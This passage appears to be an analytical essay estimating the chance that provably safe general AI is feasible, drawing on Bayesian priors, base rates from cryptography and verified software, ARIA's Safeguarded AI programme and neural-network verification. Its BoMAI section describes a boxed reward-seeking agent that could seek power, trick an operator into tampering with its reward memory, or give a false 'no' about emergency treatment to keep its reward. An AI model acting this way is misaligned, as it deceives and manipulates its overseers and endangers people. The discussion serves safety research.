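Some philosophers think a person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities, such as 0.05 to 0.6. They update on new evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every number in the range. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 would change this range to about 0.026 to 0.43.

| Starting probability | Odds | Odds after the evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
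| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.026 | About 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | About 0.43 |

The range is now about 0.03 to 0.43, which is lower and narrower. Evidence can also widen a range. A likelihood ratio of 2 would have given a range of about 0.10 to 0.75.

If someone who knows nothing starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, a state that *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* calls maximally non-committal, only conclusive evidence can narrow it. Suppose researchers find very strong evidence against feasibility, with a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000. Anyone who started at 0.9999 is still at about 0.91, and starting points closer to 1 lead to even higher figures. The full range contains all of these starting points, so after the evidence it still extends from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants to learn from evidence short of a proof must therefore start with a narrower range and justify both of its ends. This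 may still be easier than defending a single figure, because a person may be able to say why 0.001 is too low and 0.95 too high without having any reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.3.

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges lead to bad decisions. His argument used a pair of bets, which can be adapted to provable safety. A woman whose range is 0.05 to 0.6 can take either bet, both or neither:

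- She wins $12 if people build a provably safe general AI by 2100, and loses $10 if they don't.
- She wins $12 if they don't build one by 2100, and loses $10 if they do.

If she takes both bets, she is certain to gain $2. But if she considers them separately, each looks good at some probabilities in her range and bad at others. The bet on success is worth −$8.90 at 0.05 and $3.20 at 0.6, while the bet on failure is worth $10.90 at 0.05 and −$1.20 at 0.6. If she may refuse any bet that looks bad at some probability in her range, she may refuse both and miss out on a certain $2. A person with a single probability would never refuse both, because at every probability at least one of the bets is worth more than $0.

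The obvious reply is that she should consider the bets together if she knows both are on offer. Elga was not satisfied with this, because having refused one bet does not change what the other is worth. She could also pick one number from the range whenever she has to bet, and keep the range as a record of how little evidence she has. Her bets would then be as consistent as anyone's, although her choice of number would be arbitrary. Elga's argument shows that a range needs an extra rule before anyone can use it to make decisions, but not that 0.3 describes the evidence better than 0.05 to 0.6.

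### When any coherent prior is allowed

Strict subjective Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability and change according to Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. On this view, one person can start with a prior of 0.01 and another with a prior of 0.9 without either making a mistake.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti supported the requirement of coherence by showing that people who violate it will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.2 that provable safety is feasible in practice, but 0.3 that it is feasible in time. He will buy a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it is feasible in time, and sell one for 20 cents that pays $1 if it is feasible in practice. He is then 10 cents worse off and can never get the money back, because whenever the ticket he bought pays, he has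 to pay out on the one he sold.

The usual objection is that this permits almost any opinion. Subjective Bayesians reply that different priors matter less and less as people share more evidence. This is true given enough evidence, but agreement about provable safety may require a lot. If independent results each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour, a person who starts at 1 per cent needs seven of them to get above an even chance, to 56 per cent. The same seven results take a person who starts at 90 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

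People can still criticise a coherent prior for what it commits its holder to. Someone who starts at 0.001 and says that a safety proof for one useful neural network would bring them to 0.5 is committed to a likelihood ratio of 999. If they think a ratio of ten is more reasonable, they must change either their starting point or their prediction of how far the proof would move them.

Priors of exactly 0 or 1 have a worse problem, because Bayes' rule can never change them. Cromwell's rule is to avoid these values except for logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. Garrabrant and colleagues think it natural to extend the rule to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. The LessWrong reader who gave Friendly AI a probability of exactly zero because nobody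 knows what "friendly" means would have to keep that figure even if somebody found a good definition.

A critic can also correct the facts behind a prior. If a woman says 0.01 because she believes that Rice's theorem rules out safety proofs, the critic can show her the program that never opens its valve, and she will need another reason for 0.01 or a different prior. But if she had settled on 0.01 before she heard of the theorem, she can keep it without being incoherent. To change her mind, the critic would need evidence about provable safety itself or about goals that resemble it.

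## Base rates from earlier goals that had no model

People have often tried to make something nobody had ever seen, and the record of those attempts is the nearest thing to data about provably safe general AI. A base rate is the share of past cases that turned out a given way. If people reached 30 of 100 similar goals, 30 per cent would be a reasonable starting point for the next one, though the hard part is deciding which goals are similar.

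### Which past cases count

Suppose a woman of sixty smokes and runs marathons. Smokers of her age die early more often than marathon runners do, so her chance of dying early depends on which group an insurer compares her with. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which a claim fits several descriptions and its probability can change with the description. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every main interpretation of probability has a version of this problem, although many philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as a share of cases. He includes the subjective interpretation, so on his account even Bayesians who allow any coherent prior face the problem.

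Provably safe general AI falls into at least four classes:

- It is an open mathematical problem, since it requires a proof that nobody has found.
- It is a security guarantee, which has to hold even if something intelligent is looking for a way around it.
- It is an engineering first, like the first aeroplane.
- It is a utopian project, at least for those who hope it will secure a good future for everyone.

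A person can get almost any prior on provably safe general AI by choosing which class of earlier goals to compare it with. Mathematicians settle many famous conjectures, given a century or two, and engineers have reached many ambitious goals. Designers of security guarantees often prove something and then find that their definition left out an attack, as happened to Rabin. Utopian projects hardly ever deliver what their founders promised. No past case belongs to all four classes, so combining them doesn't give a base rate.

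An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions separately for smokers, runners and many other groups, and correct those that are wrong. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once in this way reduces the problem of choosing a reference class, although statistics alone cannot solve it for a single individual. Provable safety is a single case, so the best anyone can do is look at several reference classes and ask which of their features it shares.

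### Goals that people reached

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a classified report showing that this was unnecessary in principle. He had thought of the question in bed one night and proved the answer in a few minutes. His scheme needed impossibly large tables, and he presented it only as an existence theorem.

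His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes it as essentially RSA, the system that Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman later made famous. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method very like the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. The Americans knew nothing of the British work, which stayed secret until 1997. Ellis therefore took minutes to show that the goal was feasible in principle, his colleagues took almost four years to show that it was feasible in practice, and outsiders later did so independently.

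Ellis did have a partial model. He learned that a recipient could take part in encryption from an American wartime scheme, which protected telephone calls by having the recipient add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards.

The guarantee also rests on an unproven assumption. Public-key systems need a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, as the textbook chapter *Non-secret encryption* explains. Nobody has proved that one exists. Williamson wrote in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that his system's security depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for the interceptor's problem. Peter Shor discovered one in 1994, though it needs a large quantum computer. GCHQ hesitated to use its own invention because it was unsure that the method was foolproof, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept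 it Secret*.

Fully homomorphic encryption took longer. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could do any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. An outside company could then analyse a hospital's records without reading them. Basic RSA already allowed multiplication. It encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power e and keeping a remainder. Because aᵉ × bᵉ = (ab)ᵉ, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted product. But arbitrary calculations also need addition, and for thirty years every scheme could do only one of the two, or both only to a limited extent.

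Craig Gentry solved the problem in 2009. His scheme hides each message under random noise, which grows with every calculation until the message is unreadable. He made the decryption procedure simple enough for the scheme to run it on its own encrypted data. Running it under a second layer of encryption removes the old noise without exposing the message, so the calculation can continue. The proof assumed that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard, and later researchers found versions with better-tested assumptions. An early implementation took up to half an hour to refresh one encrypted bit, so here too the proof came before a practical system.

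Verified software is the closest of these cases to a safety proof. Turing sketched how to prove a program correct in 1949, and in 1967 John McCarthy and James Painter proved the correctness of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Theirs handled only simple arithmetic, and it took roughly another forty years to do the same for a compiler that programmers would want to use. Xavier Leroy's CompCert translates most of the C language, with a machine-checked proof that the translated program does what the original specifies. In 2009 it consisted of about 42,000 lines, of which 14 per cent were the compiler's algorithms and 76 per cent were proof. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested several compilers on random programs. They found mistranslations in all the others, but none in the proved parts of CompCert after six years of computer time.

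Also in 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia finished a correctness proof for seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. They showed that its 8,700 lines of C match a formal specification of about 4,900 lines. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of low-level code were correct. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take 2,300 person-years, though AI tools have begun to reduce the work needed since 2024. But Klein's team wrote the kernel with the proof in mind, and people don't write neural networks line by line.

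In each case, people could say in advance what success would look like. Ellis wanted a message that the recipient could read and an interceptor could not. Leroy wanted the translated program to behave like the original. Nobody can yet state the requirement for a general AI that exactly, so these successes are better evidence that a derivation can be found than that a specification can. They are good evidence that narrower proofs can be found, such as a proof that an AI keeps its goals, but much weaker evidence that anyone can prove it will not cause a catastrophe.

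### Goals that turned out to be impossible

By the fifth century BC, Greek geometers were trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. These tools can produce only lengths you can get from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation. A square with the same area as a circle of radius 1 has side √π, so his proof showed that the construction is impossible, settling a question that had been open for about 2,300 years.

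Inventors have designed perpetual motion machines since at least the twelfth century, when the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever. Conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s, rules out any machine that does work without a source of energy. The law rests on experiment rather than mathematical proof, but hardly anyone doubts it.

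Hilbert's programme resembles provable safety more closely. In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to put all of mathematics into a formal system and then prove, by methods nobody could dispute, that the system would never produce a contradiction. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the weaker methods Hilbert had in mind could not do so either. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic, but he had to use a principle that arithmetic itself cannot justify. Similarly, Löb's theorem implies that an agent cannot approve another that reasons from equally strong assumptions, but someone with stronger assumptions can approve both.

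While these problems were open, nobody could tell from failure alone whether they were impossible or only hard. By 1800 Fermat's Last Theorem had gone unproved for more than 160 years, although it was true. Yet people with other evidence could sometimes tell the difference. The Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle or build a perpetual motion machine, a century before Lindemann proved that π is transcendental and so the circle cannot be squared. Johann Lambert had already shown in the 1760s that π is irrational, and he suspected that it was also transcendental. A sceptic about provable safety would need a similar partial result that suggests impossibility, and the theorems found so far do not suggest it.

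### Impossible as stated, possible when revised

Obfuscation means scrambling a program's text so that people can run it but cannot understand it. The strongest definition requires that the scrambled text reveal nothing that a person could not learn just by running the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program. The main idea needs only two programs:

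1. Choose two long random passwords, a and b. Program C answers b when somebody enters a, and answers 0 to everything else.
2. Program D takes the text of any program, runs it on a, and answers 1 if the result is b. Otherwise it answers 0.
3. A person who can run C and D but cannot see their text will almost certainly never guess a. To that person, C looks just like a program that always answers 0.
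4. A person who has the scrambled text of C can enter it into D, which answers 1. They now know that C does not always answer 0.

Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled C must still output b when D runs it on a. Barak and his colleagues then combined C and D into one program to complete the proof.

They also suggested a weaker definition. A method meets it if, when one of two programs of the same length that always give the same answers is scrambled, nobody can efficiently tell which one it was. Researchers proposed the first serious candidate in 2013, and attackers broke many of the early versions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built a version on assumptions that most cryptographers consider well tested, but it is still far too slow to use.

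Sahai and Brent Waters had shown in 2013 that the weaker definition, together with standard tools, was enough to build public-key encryption and much else that people had wanted obfuscation for, even though it hides nothing that every program with the same behaviour would reveal. The 2001 theorem therefore ruled out one definition of obfuscation but left most of its intended uses possible.

Anyone estimating the chance of provable safety should therefore give a separate probability to each of several specifications. They might give 2 per cent to a proof that an AI never harms anyone and 30 per cent to a proof that it always obeys an order to shut down. Researchers who keep revising a specification until they can meet it may end up with one that no longer excludes what people feared, as with a specification that a heater can meet by never coming on. It would help if they wrote down beforehand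 which outcomes any revised version must still exclude.

Revision also changes how history looks.

| Goal | As first stated | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Achieved, on unproved assumptions | No revision needed |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Achieved, on unproved assumptions | No revision needed |
| Verified compiler and kernel | Achieved for fairly small programs | No revision needed |
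| Program obfuscation | Impossible | Achieved in 2020 |
| Hilbert's programme | Impossible | Partly achieved in 1936, with stronger methods |
| Squaring the circle | Impossible | Achieved in antiquity, using curves such as Archimedes' spiral |
| Perpetual motion | Impossible | Still impossible |

People reached three of these seven goals (43 per cent) as first stated, and six (86 per cent) if revised versions count. Neither figure is a usable base rate, because the seven were chosen for being famous and instructive.

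### How long conjectures stay open

A better sample would include ordinary cases. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* presents such a sample from the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group listed conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned, with the dates when mathematicians posed and settled them, and it updated the list in 2020.

Averaging the waiting times of solved conjectures would leave out the ones still open. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that includes each open conjecture for as long as it has been open. Suppose mathematicians settled one of four conjectures after 10 years and another after 30, while the other two are still open after 20 and 40 years. At 10 years, one of the four was settled, leaving 3/4 open. Only two were open for at least 30 years, and one of them was settled at 30. The estimated share still open after 30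 years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 per cent.

The share of conjectures on Wikipedia that were still open fell by half about every 117 years. This matches a constant chance of being solved of about 1 in 170 each year, or about 14 per cent over 25 years. The seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, provide a small check. At that rate, mathematicians would be expected to solve 0.8 of them in the first twenty years, and they solved one. Seven problems provide only weak evidence, but the institute fixed its list before anyone knew the outcomes.

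Settling a conjecture can also mean refuting it. If provable safety is like an open conjecture, there is a 14 per cent chance that somebody settles the question within 25 years, and the answer might be that no proof exists. If both answers are equally likely, the chance of a positive one in that time is about 7 per cent.

Bergal lists several ways in which the sample may mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes conjectures look easier than they are. But a conjecture solved within a year rarely becomes famous, so the notable ones may be unusually hard. The first effect can be large. Suppose people reach 20 of 100 goals, and 90 per cent of the successes are later remembered but only 15 per cent of the failures. The remembered goals will then include 18 successes and 12 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 60 per cent when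 it was actually 20 per cent.

Squaring the circle is famous partly because it ended in a theorem. A goal that was possible, but that people gave up on after forty years, leaves little record and is easily forgotten. If provable safety is feasible but too hard, it belongs with those forgotten goals, and we can't tell how common they are from a list of famous cases.

The rate for conjectures is probably changing as well. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its then-unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models were dramatically changing how people do research. A yearly chance of 1 in 170 may therefore be too low for conjectures that anyone can write down, since it was estimated mostly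 from centuries of work without AI. Selection affects this evidence too. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" and said the models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. Provable safety is not on any such list because nobody has stated it precisely enough.

### Turning a waiting time into a prior

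Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a person who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Suppose there is a constant but unknown chance p that it rises on any day, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. If p is now the yearly chance of success, the chance that n failures will be followed by another is

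∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 25 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year would be 1/27, or nearly 4 per cent.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to the arrival of general AI and found its estimates far too high. With one-year trials, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. The result also depends on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure is 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

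The rule of succession is equivalent to imagining one success and one failure before the real record begins. Davidson's remedy is to keep the imaginary success and add more imaginary failures, until the first year's chance is a believable 1/k. After n real failures, the next year's chance is 1/(k + n). The chance of no success in n years is therefore

(k − 1)/k × k/(k + 1) × … × (k + n − 2)/(k + n − 1) = (k − 1)/(k + n − 1)

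since everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success reaches one half after k − 1 years, so k is roughly how long a person expects to wait for an even chance, assuming the goal can be reached at all.

Davidson chose k for general AI by comparing several reference classes.

| Reference class | First year's chance | Davidson's view of its relevance to general AI |
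|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
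| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and warned that all the arguments behind it were fairly weak.

For provable safety, conjectures should matter more than they did for Davidson, because the goal is partly a proof. The reference class he trusted most should matter less. He justified it by noting that experts consider general AI feasible in principle and that well-funded organisations are trying to build it. Both are less true of general AI with a safety proof. He also drew on 11 research goals with a median completion time of 75 years, but all 11 were successes, so he lowered his cautious estimate.

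A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. The complaint is fair if the formula is meant to describe research literally, but it matters less if k only summarises how long someone expects to wait. Davidson also tested models in which a goal needs several steps in sequence, so the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. With ten steps, that chance took about fifty years to overtake the simple model's. If provable safety needs many steps, the failures of the first 25 years are even weaker evidence against it than the simple formula implies.

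### Leaving room for impossibility

As n grows, (k − 1)/(k + n − 1) shrinks towards zero, so under this formula eventual success is certain. This is because Laplace's and Davidson's priors assign no probability to p = 0. Applied to squaring the circle with k = 300, the formula would have given an 88 per cent probability of a solution within 2,300 years.

Anyone who thinks the goal may be impossible has to give that possibility its own probability. The failed-search formula then applies, where 1 − q, the chance of no success so far if the goal is feasible, equals (k − 1)/(k + n − 1). The table uses an even prior and 25 years of failure, from Yudkowsky's book-length treatment of Friendly AI in 2001 to 2026. The last column gives the chance that the goal is feasible and researchers achieve it within another twenty years.

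| First year's chance | No success in 25 years, if feasible | Feasible, after 25 failures | Success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 54% | 0.35 | 9% |
| 1/170 | 87% | 0.47 | 4% |
| 1/300 | 92% | 0.48 | 3% |

The top row implies a q of 0.46, which is far too high for such a small effort. A first-year chance of 1/300 gives about 0.08, within the reasonable range of 0.01 to 0.1. If we counted only from MIRI's first workshop in 2012, there would be 14 failures, and the 0.35 in the top row would rise to 0.40.

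Years with little research should count as less than a full trial. Davidson made this adjustment for ancient history. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 came to between 139 and 220 modern years. Likewise, if many more people, or AI systems, start looking for a safety proof, twenty calendar years could contain far more than twenty trials, and the figures in the last column would be too low.

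Davidson started with a 10 to 20 per cent probability that general AI is impossible. Starting from 20 per cent, the failures from 1956 to 2020 raise that probability to 23 per cent if the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, but to 67 per cent if it was 1/10. He thought the larger increase was implausible and took it as a reason to reject high first-year chances. The starting probability of impossibility should probably be higher for provable safety, since human brains show that general intelligence is possible and there is no similar evidence that a proof of safety is.

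Failures alone take a very long time to justify confidence that a goal is impossible. With an even prior and k = 300, someone looking back in 1882 on 2,300 years of failed attempts to square the circle would still have given it a 10 per cent chance of being possible, until Lindemann's theorem reduced that chance to zero. If each ancient year counted for less than a modern one, the figure before the theorem would have been higher than 10 per cent.

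## What attempts at guaranteed safety have shown

Attempts to guarantee the safety of AI itself are more direct evidence than old conjectures and encryption schemes, which can only suggest a starting point for an estimate. Researchers have proved safety properties of an idealised general agent and of small neural networks, AI has begun to write difficult proofs, and a British government agency has put £59 million towards guaranteeing AI safety. Nobody has produced a safety proof for a working general AI, but these attempts show which parts of such a proof people can already write.

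### Proofs about an AI's plans

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested that people could demand a proof that each action an AI recommends is safe, even if its neural network remains inscrutable. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They called this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) formally defines guaranteed safe AI as requiring a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This guarantee may be weaker than a deductive proof. For example, it may hold only in the long run.

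Suppose an AI plans how much water to release from a reservoir over the next six hours. The reservoir now holds 80 units of water and must never hold more than 100. The world model assumes that at most 5 units flow in each hour.

- One plan releases 2 units an hour. The reservoir gains at most 3 an hour and ends with at most 98, so the verifier approves the plan.
- Another plan releases 1 unit an hour. The reservoir could reach 104, so the verifier rejects the plan, even though the usual inflow is only 3 and the level would normally reach just 92.

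The verifier needs only a little arithmetic, and it doesn't matter how the AI came up with the plan. Dalrymple et al. recommend making the world model pessimistic in this way where feasible, so that it allows for more than is likely to happen.

For a narrow task like this, a guarantee is clearly feasible in practice. A general AI also writes software, gives advice and argues with people, and the effects of what it writes depend on what people do next. If nobody can rule out that an email will persuade someone to do something terrible, a pessimistic verifier has to block every email. The reservoir would have the same problem if its world model allowed for an inflow of 20 units an hour, because the verifier would then approve only plans that released nearly 17 an hour, which would empty the reservoir in normal weather. A system that blocks most of what a general AI does is no longer a general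 AI, so success with reservoirs is only weak evidence that the method will work for one.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thought it would be very hard to collect data about starting conditions that is accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. He was puzzled that advocates of formal verification mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers had understood for decades. Chip designers, for instance, prove small components correct but still rely on simulation to test larger designs.

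*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. The speaker said that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not yet understand all the DNA and RNA in the human body. He supported using AI to write verified software but did not think it could replace other work on AI safety.

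Defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The reservoir's model, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the world and is still good enough. This reply is strong for narrow specifications, but a specification that forbids any catastrophe needs a model of every way an AI could cause one.

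Defenders also expect AI to become much better at mathematics, so they don't think the slow spread of formal methods so far is a good guide to the future. This argument is reasonable for proofs that people have avoided because they take too much work. It is less convincing for biology, where even an excellent mathematician would have to wait for experimental results.

AI might learn the world model instead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error the simplification introduced.

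Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because its errors can still lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 999 plans out of 1,000, but rates the remaining plan, which would be disastrous, as the best of all. An AI that always takes the best-rated plan will choose the disastrous one.

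These objections are strong evidence that a proof covering everything an AI might do to living things or societies won't be ready in time. They count much less against a proof that an AI keeps its goals, since that mostly requires a model of a computer. None of them affects whether either proof is possible in principle.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice at ARIA, where he set up the Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with a verifier as gatekeeper. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind such gatekeepers.

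ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop AI that could use its verification tools, but he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA stopped the selection because he thought it would probably have rejected every applicant.

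ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools, cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

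The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its results so far are modest, and its toolkit is still in development. A team that ARIA features interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled the chains mathematically. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. This would be useful, but a firewall has a fairly exact specification and doesn't need to be intelligent, so a success would provide little evidence about whether general AI can be made provably safe.

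ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. It reported no mathematical obstacle, so the change is evidence about whether provably safe general AI will arrive in time. Suppose ARIA had a 30 per cent chance of giving up on gatekeepers by now if such an AI were going to arrive in time, and a 60 per cent chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2, which lowers a probability of 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. Anyone who had already lowered their estimate because AI was advancing quickly should use a ratio closer to 1, since the speed of progress was also ARIA's main reason for the change.

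### A general agent in a sealed room

The most complete safety proof for a general agent comes from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, BoMAI, learns from rewards. A very capable agent of this kind is dangerous because seizing power could let it give itself the highest reward forever. BoMAI is designed to remove that incentive.

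1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards.
2. Its work is divided into episodes, and it cares only about the reward in the current one.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are zero.
4. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, by which time the episode's rewards are fixed. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it.

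BoMAI also has to believe this, and it has to learn how the world works from experience. Suppose it is considering two world models. In the safe model, its reward is whatever the operator gives. In the dangerous model, its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have made identical predictions, so no amount of ordinary experience will distinguish them. But an agent that believes the dangerous model has a reason to trick the operator into changing the memory after leaving the room.

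Cohen and his co-authors addressed this through BoMAI's prior. To predict rewards during an episode, the dangerous model has to track events outside the room, which should take more memory. They therefore multiplied each model's prior weight by β, where β is between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory it uses during an episode. If the dangerous model needs ten more units than the honest one and the two are otherwise equal, its relative weight is β¹⁰, which is about a thousandth when β is 0.5 and a ten-billionth when β is 0.1.

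They proved two main results. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who shows it what to do. And as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a model that gives it no reason to interfere with the outside world. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that would make BoMAI dangerous needs more memory than the true one.
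- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence to support the assumption about memory and found that successful game-playing programs tended to use more memory in larger environments. This is encouraging, but those programs were far simpler than anything that models the world.

BoMAI is also impossible to build as described. It has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and its inventors called it "not remotely tractable". They also don't say when BoMAI becomes safe, only that it probably does at some point, which is too weak a guarantee for an AI that can cause a catastrophe in its first week.

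Cohen had published an earlier version in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered small prizes for useful comments. Wei Dai won one for objecting that BoMAI might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards. He also imagined an operator asking whether a patient needed emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if the right answer was yes, because a yes would make the operator rush out and end the episode. Cohen accepted that BoMAI would aim for answers that sound plausible, but thought people could safely adjust the set-up once the AI had no reason to seek outside power.

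Paul Christiano thought people using BoMAI would fall behind competitors whose AI gave answers that were actually good. He also argued that anyone who judges an AI's safety in the limit should judge its usefulness the same way, and Cohen agreed. Cohen later replaced two of the original assumptions with the assumption about memory.

This is substantial evidence for feasibility in principle, at least for a modest specification. There is a proof that an agent that is general by a reasonable definition probably loses any reason to seek outside power. Someone who would accept that specification and the proof's assumptions should already put the probability of feasibility in principle close to 1. The proof doesn't settle whether anyone could guarantee safety from the start, and it is only weak evidence for feasibility in practice, because nobody knows whether a usable version would keep the guarantee.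 The work by Demski and his co-authors on agents that trust their successors has the same limitation.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Other researchers begin with existing networks. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and has two units. One outputs x − 0.5 and the other outputs 0.5 − x, except that each outputs 0 when its result would be negative. The network adds the two outputs, and the specification is that the total never exceeds 0.6.

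A verifier could first bound each unit's output separately. Each output is between 0 and 0.5, so the total is at most 1, which is too loose a bound to prove the specification. The verifier could then split the inputs at x = 0.5. Below that point the first unit always outputs 0, and above it the second does, so the total is at most 0.5 in both cases. This proves the specification for infinitely many inputs.

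Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A good verifier therefore has to find ranges tight enough to avoid most splits.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared thirteen verifiers. In the main part of the competition, the winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. One well-known test uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. Some of the original proofs took days, but the competition allowed only about two minutes per proof.

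The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had been a test problem since 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many. One of the competition's tests used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but these classified images and had only two or three layers. The team behind one of the verifiers has begun work on methods for large GPT-type models.

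The difference in specifications is probably a bigger problem than the difference in size. A typical task was to prove that no tiny change to an image's pixels could change the label the network gave it. Some tasks covered every possible state of a simple control system with two to six variables. These specifications are exact, but nobody can write down the set of all requests that might lead a language model to help with a catastrophe.

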